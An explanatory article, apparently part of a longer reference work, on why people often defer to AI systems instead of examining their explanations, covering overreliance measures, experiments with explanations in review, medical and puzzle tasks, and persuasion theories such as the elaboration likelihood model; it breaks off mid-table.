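# Cognitive engagement with AI explanations: why people defer to models when explanations are effortful to use

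## What does it mean to engage with an AI explanation?

Cognitive engagement with AI explanations is the effortful thinking people do about the reason an AI system gives for its answer. Developers show reasons partly so that people can catch wrong answers, but in experiments since about 2021, people have often accepted the answer without working through the reason. Researchers account for this in two main ways. One is that people who lack the motivation or ability to examine an explanation fall back on rules of thumb. The other is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they are likely to gain from it.

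The question comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) cites a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, in which "misuse" meant relying on automation too much and "disuse" meant relying on it too little.

### The decision and the explanation

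Most of the experiments share a set-up defined in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). An AI makes a recommendation about a single case and may explain it. A person then makes the final decision, drawing on the case, the recommendation and any explanation. The person might be a doctor looking at a scan beside a program's diagnosis, or a paid online worker deciding whether a beer review is positive.

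Researchers run these studies in two versions. In the concurrent version, the person sees the case and the AI's answer together. In the sequential version, the person first commits to an answer alone, then sees the AI's and may switch. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the concurrent version because people at work seldom record an independent judgement before they consult the AI, and because a first answer can anchor the second. But only the sequential version shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, which is probably why it is more common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one (some used both).

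An explanation, here, is whatever the system shows beyond its answer as the reason for that answer. It usually takes one of three forms.

Highlighted evidence shows which parts of the case most influenced the model's answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which finds such evidence by repeatedly removing parts of the input, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a short weighted list to the results. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

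A written rationale is an argument for the AI's answer in ordinary sentences. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people multiple-choice logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with a sentence or two supporting the AI's choice. Language models now write such text on demand, but at the time no program could write acceptable rationales for these questions, so the researchers produced them by hand. They shortened a textbook's explanations of the correct options and wrote arguments in the same tone for the incorrect ones.

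A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its final answer, which users see in full or as a summary. Asked how many days lie between 3 March and 20 May, a model might first write that 28 days of March remain, that April has 30 and that 20 days of May follow, and then answer 78. A reader can check each number, and would easily see the mistake if the model had given April 31 days. Longer traces are harder to check, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that a reader's chance of finding a flawed step depends on how the system presents the trace. A trace is also not a dependable record of what the model computed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites evidence of this and adds that users often treat traces as dependable records anyway.

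Designers expected that engaging with explanations would help people catch errors, because people have knowledge about the world that a model lacks. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis rests on an irrelevant symptom can reject it. Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence for this idea. They trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier in effect detected snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each picture drove the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

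The result is striking, but the conditions were favorable. Highlighting exposes this kind of flaw well, the students knew what a spurious correlation was, and the question concerned the classifier as a whole. Someone deciding one case at a time often sees an explanation with nothing obviously wrong in it. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model highlights the praise and classifies the review as positive. The highlighted words are positive, so only a person who reads the rest of the review will find the mistake.

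### Seeing, engaging, trusting and relying

In the film review example, a person sees the explanation when the highlighted sentence appears on the screen and their eyes pass over it. They engage when they think with some effort about the review or the highlight, for instance by asking whether one enthusiastic sentence represents the whole review. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) counts both doing the task alone and verifying the AI's answer as engagement. It contrasts these with simply going along with the AI, and allows that people can fall anywhere in between.

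An experimenter who adds an explanation to the screen controls only what people see. Isolating even the effect of seeing it takes some care, because the AI's answer usually appears at the same time and also influences people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two by showing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision.

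Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision. A driver may distrust a navigation app but follow it anyway because there is no time to look at a map. Trust and reliance are only loosely related, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people decide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following it. The correlation between stated trust and how often people used the AI's explanations was 0.26, or about 7% of the variation.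 People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less trust.

Deference means accepting the AI's answer without checking it, whether or not the answer is right. A record of which answers people accepted or rejected doesn't show who checked. One person can follow a trace line by line, miss the error and accept a wrong answer, while another can accept a right answer without reading any of the trace. To tell them apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as reading times or a log of which sources people opened. Raees and Papangelis complain that studies of methods for raising engagement barely measure how people engage with those methods. Much of the evidence about engagement is therefore indirect, with researchers inferring that people thought harder because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

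### Measuring reliance

The basic measures are simple rates:

- **Overreliance** is the number of wrong AI answers the person accepts, divided by the number of wrong AI answers.
- **Underreliance** is the number of right AI answers the person rejects, divided by the number of right AI answers.
- **Appropriate reliance** means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. As a rate, it is the share of all cases in which the person does so.

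In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Person A accepts every answer. Person B accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. For the 12 wrong answers B rejects, B has to find the correct answer without the AI's help, and does so for 9.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 8 |
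| Wrong AI answers rejected, then solved | 0 | 9 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 12.5% |
| Appropriate reliance | 80% | 82% |
| Final score (of 100) | 80 | 79 |

B has caught more than half of the AI's mistakes and still scores a point less than A, who may not have read a single case. Engagement can thus cut overreliance without raising accuracy. The reason is visible in the formula for the final score. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, overreliance is $o$, underreliance is $u$, and the person solves a share $s$ of the wrong answers they reject, then

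$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)s.$$

B's score is $0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.79$, or 79 out of 100. B loses 10 points by rejecting right answers and gains 9 by correcting wrong ones. To beat A, B would have to correct at least 11 of the 12 wrong answers it rejects. On a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong "yes" gives the correct "no", so $s$ equals 1 and B would score 82.

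Skill at the task can matter far more than how well people use the explanations. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both people accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%.

The overall share of AI answers that people accept is an even worse guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. On a yes-or-no task, that person's accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow. A single rate of appropriate reliance can also mislead, because it combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is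 wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), so the improvement did not come from catching more errors.

There is also something odd about Person B's figures. B's overreliance is more than three times B's underreliance, which makes B look like someone who leans on the AI too much. But B would have scored higher by accepting everything, which makes B look like someone who leans on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a different definition. Their reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI when the AI's answer differs from the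 person's own first answer:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own first answer}].$$

They compare this with the level that an ideally rational decision-maker would choose given the same information, and divide the person's shortfall into two losses. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases. The distinction matters for explanations in particular. Telling B that the AI is right 80% of the time might correct how often B follows it, but B has to look at the cases to find the 20 bad answers.

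Some studies calculate overreliance differently, which can change the figure a lot. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of cases where the person started out right and switched to the AI's wrong answer by the number of cases where the two initially disagreed. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no task with the same AI, a person working alone is right on 60 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. They disagree with the AI on 30 cases. If they switch to the AI's answer on 4 of the 10 cases where only they were right, and keep their own answer wherever the AI agreed with it, they accept 14 of the 20 wrong answers. Their overreliance rate is 70% by the definition above and 13% by this formula. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a good reason for the narrower count, which is that nobody can infer reliance from a person's final answer when their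 first answer already matched the AI's. But readers should check the denominator before comparing overreliance figures across studies.

Fok and Weld object more fundamentally that all such rates judge reliance by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, they have chosen sensibly, but if that answer is one of the AI's rare errors, their choice counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two could be expected to do better. On that view, a high overreliance rate does not by itself prove bad judgement.

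### Why experimenters match the AI to people

When an AI is much better than the people it advises, almost anything that makes them follow it more will raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues tabulate an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People could have reached about the same score as the assisted group without examining any explanation, by following the AI on a random 65% of reviews and judging the rest alone.

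Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI did about as well as unaided people. The AI was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, compared with 87% and 85% for people in pilot tests. On the law-school questions, it was right on 65%, compared with 67% for people. When accuracy is this similar, people who accept every AI answer do no better than they would alone. The pair also has more room to beat either member, since each may be able to correct the other's mistakes. The researchers set the pay accordingly, with bonuses on the review tasks for scoring above 90% and 95%, which nobody could reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

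Matching the AI's accuracy to people's makes for a fairer but less realistic test of explanations. If an AI is right on 95 of 100 cases, someone who rejects right answers at Person B's rate loses about 12 points and can gain at most 5 by correcting the AI's errors. Matched experiments therefore show whether explanations can help people find errors, but not whether looking for errors is worthwhile when the AI is much stronger than the person.

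## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer often doesn't help people catch its mistakes, and sometimes makes them worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who matched the AI's accuracy to people's so that explanations had a fair chance to help.

The study began with 1,626 online workers. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task. Participants judged 50 beer or book reviews, or answered 20 law-school questions, and learned after each one whether they were right. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which gave reasons for either the AI's answer alone or its top two answers. An "adaptive" version included reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

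On every task, adding explanations made people no more accurate, to a significant degree, than showing them only the AI's answer and its confidence. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights of the words behind the answer reached 88%. The quality of the highlighting made little difference. People who saw convincing phrases picked by hand by a researcher scored no better than those who saw LIME's automatic highlights.

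Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, people's accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one percentage point on the first group is enough to offset a loss of five points on the second.

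On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on its mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues think this happened because most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants saw the AI get obvious cases wrong and learned to discount it. Of those sampled, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law-school questions. If so, participants' own ability to read a review protected them more than the explanation did.

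The adaptive version reduced agreement when the AI's confidence was low, but it didn't significantly raise final scores. Making people more doubtful isn't enough, because a less confident AI can still be right. In each set, the AI was less confident on 25 reviews but correct on 18 of them, so someone who doubts all 25 will reject right answers along with wrong ones.

Among participants who mentioned using the AI's highlights in reviews, about 30% said they used them to read faster and 17% to check the AI's decision. On the law-school questions, only 2% reported checking the AI's decision, perhaps because following a written argument takes more work than glancing at a highlighted phrase.

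*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from two other datasets. An AI's prediction improved people's decisions, and adding an explanation had no significant further effect. One group saw predictions without explanations. Without that group, the researchers would have compared explained AI with no AI and wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement.

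### Learning as a sign of engagement

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used learning as a sign of engagement in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether people thought about an explanation. Someone who thinks about the explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" should do better the next time a meal contains avocado.

Their participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fiber. The 24 questions covered eight nutrition facts, with three questions for each fact. The first question measured what the person already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third showed whether they had learned anything. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

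$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

A person who goes from 50% to 70% has made up 20 of the 50 points available, so $c$ is 0.4. (When the later score is lower, the formula divides by the first score instead.)

Each of the three experiments compared one form of AI help with two kinds of ordinary feedback. In the first kind, people answered and then saw only "Correct" or "Not quite". In the second, they also saw a one-sentence explanation. The table gives the average improvement while people had the AI's help and the learning that remained afterwards.

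| Form of AI help | Improvement with AI's help | Learning from AI's help | Learning from "Correct" or "Not quite" | Learning from feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

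In the first experiment, the AI's help improved people's choices, but they learned no more than people who received feedback without explanations. People could learn from the explanations, because those who received the same sentences as feedback learned much more. Asking people to answer first didn't help them learn either. They switched to the AI's answer often enough to improve their choices, but they didn't learn from its explanation.

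Only the third design, which gave an explanation without a recommendation, led to both better choices and learning. People had no recommendation to copy, so they had to work out which meal the explanation supported. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this experiment with new participants and found the same pattern. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations without recommendations than people who don't.

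This is good evidence that people skim an explanation when an answer sits beside it, but the layout in the third experiment may also have drawn more attention to the explanation. Its green arrows pointed at the explanation, while in the other two experiments they pointed at the recommended meal. More importantly, the researchers simulated the AI and made it right every time, though they told participants it could be wrong. The experiments therefore can't show whether explanations without recommendations help people catch errors.

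### More confidence without more accuracy

The staged experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* included wrong AI answers. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. For each puzzle, they chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from an older image-recognition network.

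| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, with no gain in confidence. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In the 206 cases where a participant's first answer had differed from the AI's, 33.7% of participants' answers were right when the AI was wrong, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which could easily be chance.

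With 27 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The same researchers ran a larger comparison with 100 students in five groups, using visual puzzles that the AI got right 60% of the time. Students' accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, while copying the AI every time would have scored 60%. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference. But when the researchers switched to law-school questions and explanations from ChatGPT-5, accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone, so the failure of explanations on visual puzzles doesn't extend to every task.

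A developer who relied on users' confidence would have thought the puzzle explanations worked. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that people's ratings can even favor the explanation that helps them less. Participants looked at photographs of food and decided whether its fat content exceeded a stated percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation and explained it by either listing the main ingredients it had recognized or showing four plates it considered similar.

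The 65 people who used both kinds of explanation trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with example plates. Because the question was yes-or-no, their wrong answers matched the AI's, so they over-relied on it 52% and 37% of the time. Explanations improved overall accuracy in this experiment from 68% to 74%, although only 19 people were in the group that saw recommendations without explanations.

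Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which 183 people had to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Researchers often use such "proxy tasks" to test whether people understand an explanation. This time the preference reversed, and most people favored the example plates. They rated the ingredient lists as harder work. The two kinds of explanation led to equally accurate predictions, so the proxy task didn't show that one of them would be worse at exposing mistakes.

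The researchers think that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. They suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding and accepted the AI's recommendation to avoid the effort. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and 8 preferred the example plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made participants think about them. This complicates research, because asking people to describe their thinking can create the engagement that researchers want to observe.

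### Where people look

Eye tracking avoids that problem. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care physicians wore glasses that recorded their gaze in a simulated hospital room. They examined a mannequin standing in for a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physicians could change their minds. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI, and made some of them unsafe.

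The physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the additional looks were at the recommended doses. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, which is not a significant difference. It seems that they noticed something wrong with the dose but didn't turn to the explanations to find out why. They had seen the explanations, since they looked at each kind at least three times as often as its size on the screen would predict. There was no relation between how much they looked at an explanation and how useful they later said it was.

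A sample of nineteen people is too small to rule out some increase in attention to the explanations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which describes a similar simulation, also found that physicians paid more attention to the advice when it was unsafe, but not to the explanations. They rejected unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but still accepted some unsafe ones.

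A different kind of explanation did change where people looked. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers had again prepared the AI's advice in advance, and it was wrong on 6 of 24 images. Half the participants could open a card that listed which region of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for.

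When the advice was wrong, people with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray instead of 4.3. They accepted 43.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 48.8% in the other group, but Han and colleagues don't treat that gap as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking at the X-ray more also doesn't mean they understood it better. Still, the card got people to look back at the evidence, which the explanations in the intensive-care study apparently did not.

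### Clinicians with faulty advice

The largest clinical test is a randomized trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the trial, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, in the form of heatmaps over the X-rays.

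The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who asked what those areas had to do with pneumonia would have had good reason to reject the prediction.

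| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't show that heatmaps are useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left 4.1 points of the loss. This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration had urged developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians could review it.

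Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. Some clinicians in the trial may have looked carefully at the heatmaps without knowing that a bright patch over bone was a warning sign, so the trial doesn't show that they ignored the heatmaps. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment, by contrast, had studied machine learning.

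Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan it based its prediction on. The additional gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

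*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result in favor of explanations. Factory workers inspecting products had a median error rate five times lower when the AI showed heatmaps than when it gave only its prediction. For radiologists looking for lung lesions, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without lesions, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without.

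The explanations may have helped because these were experts doing tasks close to their own work, and a heatmap on a product or a lung shows them where to look. The radiologists detected 90.4% of diseased cases with or without heatmaps, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, also found that explanations improved accuracy. But it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their accuracy.

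### What meta-analyses add

People working with an AI do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If people reliably accepted the AI's right answers and corrected its wrong ones, they would do better with the AI than either would alone.

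*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to update this kind of evidence by finding new experiments, extracting their results and adding them to the average. It estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap, so the higher figure is not clear evidence that the problem has grown, but the gap remains when newer studies are included.

Both averages compare people using AI with the better of the two working alone, so they show how much room explanations have to improve results but don't isolate the effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. That fits Bansal's experiment with book reviews, where people caught the AI's mistakes mainly because they could already see the right answer.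 Helping people who can't see it is harder, but explanations did so in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

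## Why do people trust by rule of thumb when they lack motivation or ability?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer without making them better at judging it. Similarly, a speech or an advertisement can persuade people with its arguments, but also with a confident speaker, a famous name or sheer length. Around 1980, psychologists who study persuasion began to work out when each happens. They concluded that people examine an argument if they are both willing and able to, and otherwise judge it by whatever is easiest to notice.

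### Two ways to judge a message

The best-known version is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes the model's two routes. On the central route, a person considers the argument carefully and works it into what they already believe. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness, their own mood, or the number and length of the arguments.

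Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model draws a similar distinction. Systematic processing means judging a message by its content. Heuristic processing means applying a simple learned rule, such as "experts are usually right", to a surface cue. In Chaiken's model, people can do both at once, and they stop thinking when they feel sure enough for the purpose at hand. For example, a star rating may be enough to choose a film but not a surgeon.

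Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the role of motivation in 1981. Students heard a recording that argued for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers told some students that their university might introduce the exam the next year, and others that it might do so in ten years. They also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the recording came from a national commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source.

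Ability matters in a similar way. When Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock distracted students during a message, weak arguments became more persuasive and strong ones less so, because the distracted students were less able to tell them apart.

People might take either route when they use AI. Suppose a loan officer is tired at the end of the day. An AI recommends approving a school caretaker's application and shows a bar chart of the factors behind its recommendation. The longest bar is for income, which the chart gives as $480,000 a year.

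If the officer processes the chart systematically, they read the longest bar and wonder whether a caretaker could earn that much. They open the payslip and find that the figure is 48,000 dollars. Someone typed an extra zero, so the main reason for the recommendation is false. The chart helped only because the officer compared it with what they know about caretakers and then checked the payslip.

If the officer processes the chart heuristically, they see five tidy bars, four of them in the applicant's favor, with figures to two decimal places. The chart looks like the output of a competent system, so they approve the loan. A chart with the correct income would have reassured them just as much.

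People need both motivation and ability to evaluate an explanation carefully. A veteran loan officer may know how to read the chart but not care enough to do it near the end of the workday, while a trainee may care a great deal but not know what the length of a bar means. Either could approve the loan because the chart looks credible.

Surprise can also push people towards careful thought. Springer and Whittaker suggest that people examine how a system works mainly when it violates their expectations. That would help people catch an absurd income, but not a plausible mistake such as 58,000 dollars instead of 48,000. Even when people are surprised, they may not turn to the explanation. In the intensive-care study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians who received unsafe advice looked back at the recommended dose, but not at the reasons for it.

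### What people lack when they fall back on cues

Researchers applied these models to websites before they applied them to AI. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) recounts a survey of 2,500 people about what they notice when deciding whether to trust a site. Respondents most often mentioned how the design looked.

Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, apply the idea to explanations. They argue that developers of explanation techniques implicitly assume that users can and will attend to every part of an explanation, whereas users are more likely to rely on quick, intuitive thinking. They use Daniel Kahneman's terms, "System 1" for intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, analytical thinking.

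Liao and Sundar developed this into a fuller account of trust, which separates a model's trustworthiness from the cues that users see. Trustworthiness depends on what the model can do, what its makers intended and whether it reaches its answers in a sound way. Users can't observe any of this directly. They see predictions, accuracy figures, explanations and the design of the screen, and they judge these cues either systematically or by rule of thumb. One user may therefore study what a bar chart shows, while another only notices that it is there.

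Liao and Sundar use "ability" and "motivation" broadly. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) draws on a related model that adds "opportunity", which separates what a person is able to do from what the situation allows. The table applies these ideas to the loan officer.

| What is missing | How it might affect the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | Doesn't know what the length of a bar represents |
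| Knowledge of the subject | Doesn't know what a caretaker usually earns |
| Time | Has three minutes for each application |
| Mental capacity | Is tired, or is answering the phone while reading |
| High stakes | Thinks a bad decision on a small loan hardly matters |
| A worthwhile return on effort | Expects checking to take long and find nothing |
| A taste for effortful thinking | Dislikes working through figures |
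| A single clear goal | Wants to be accurate but also has a daily quota |

Psychologists measure how much people seek out and enjoy effortful thinking with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", which Cacioppo and Petty introduced in 1982. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. The score doesn't measure ability, so someone who is good at thinking can still score low.

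If this account is right, explanations may be least useful to the people who most need help. Liao and Varshney cite a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to feel satisfied with them without good reason.

But less knowledge doesn't always make people easier to mislead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* groups users by how well they knew the problem. People who were somewhat familiar with it but doubted they could solve it seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with such a summary than with the answer alone. A simple version of the account would predict that complete novices are the easiest to mislead. Perhaps people with a little knowledge find the summary plausible but can't spot its flaw.

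### The explainability heuristic and empty explanations

Liao and Sundar describe several rules of thumb that AI systems can trigger. Some people believe that machines are more reliable than humans, and some take numbers as a sign of intelligence. The rule that matters most here is the explainability heuristic, by which people assume a system is competent because it explains itself, without examining the explanation.

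Researchers can test for this heuristic by giving people a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information. People who use the heuristic should trust a system with a placebic explanation about as much as one with a real explanation. People with enough motivation and ability should respond only to the real explanation. A full test therefore has to vary both the explanation and the reader's motivation or ability.

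The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush), and some heard an empty one: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

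| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favor | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The pattern fits the theory. The empty reason worked as well as the real one when agreeing was a minor inconvenience, but it made no difference when the inconvenience was greater.

But the groups were very small. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason helped 33 percentage points more with small favors than with large ones, with a standard error of 19 points, so chance could plausibly have produced the difference. Gelman also notes that later writers, including Kahneman, left out the large favors and reported that almost any reason will do.

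The follow-up evidence is unfavorable too. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more photocopier studies and found that people did attend to the reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two of the studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, though their conditions and wording weren't exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is reasonable but much weaker than the popular version of the finding. Letting a stranger go first is also a courtesy, so people may agree without believing the reason is any good.

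*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan a day's meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations of how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and how certain the recommendation was.

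| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
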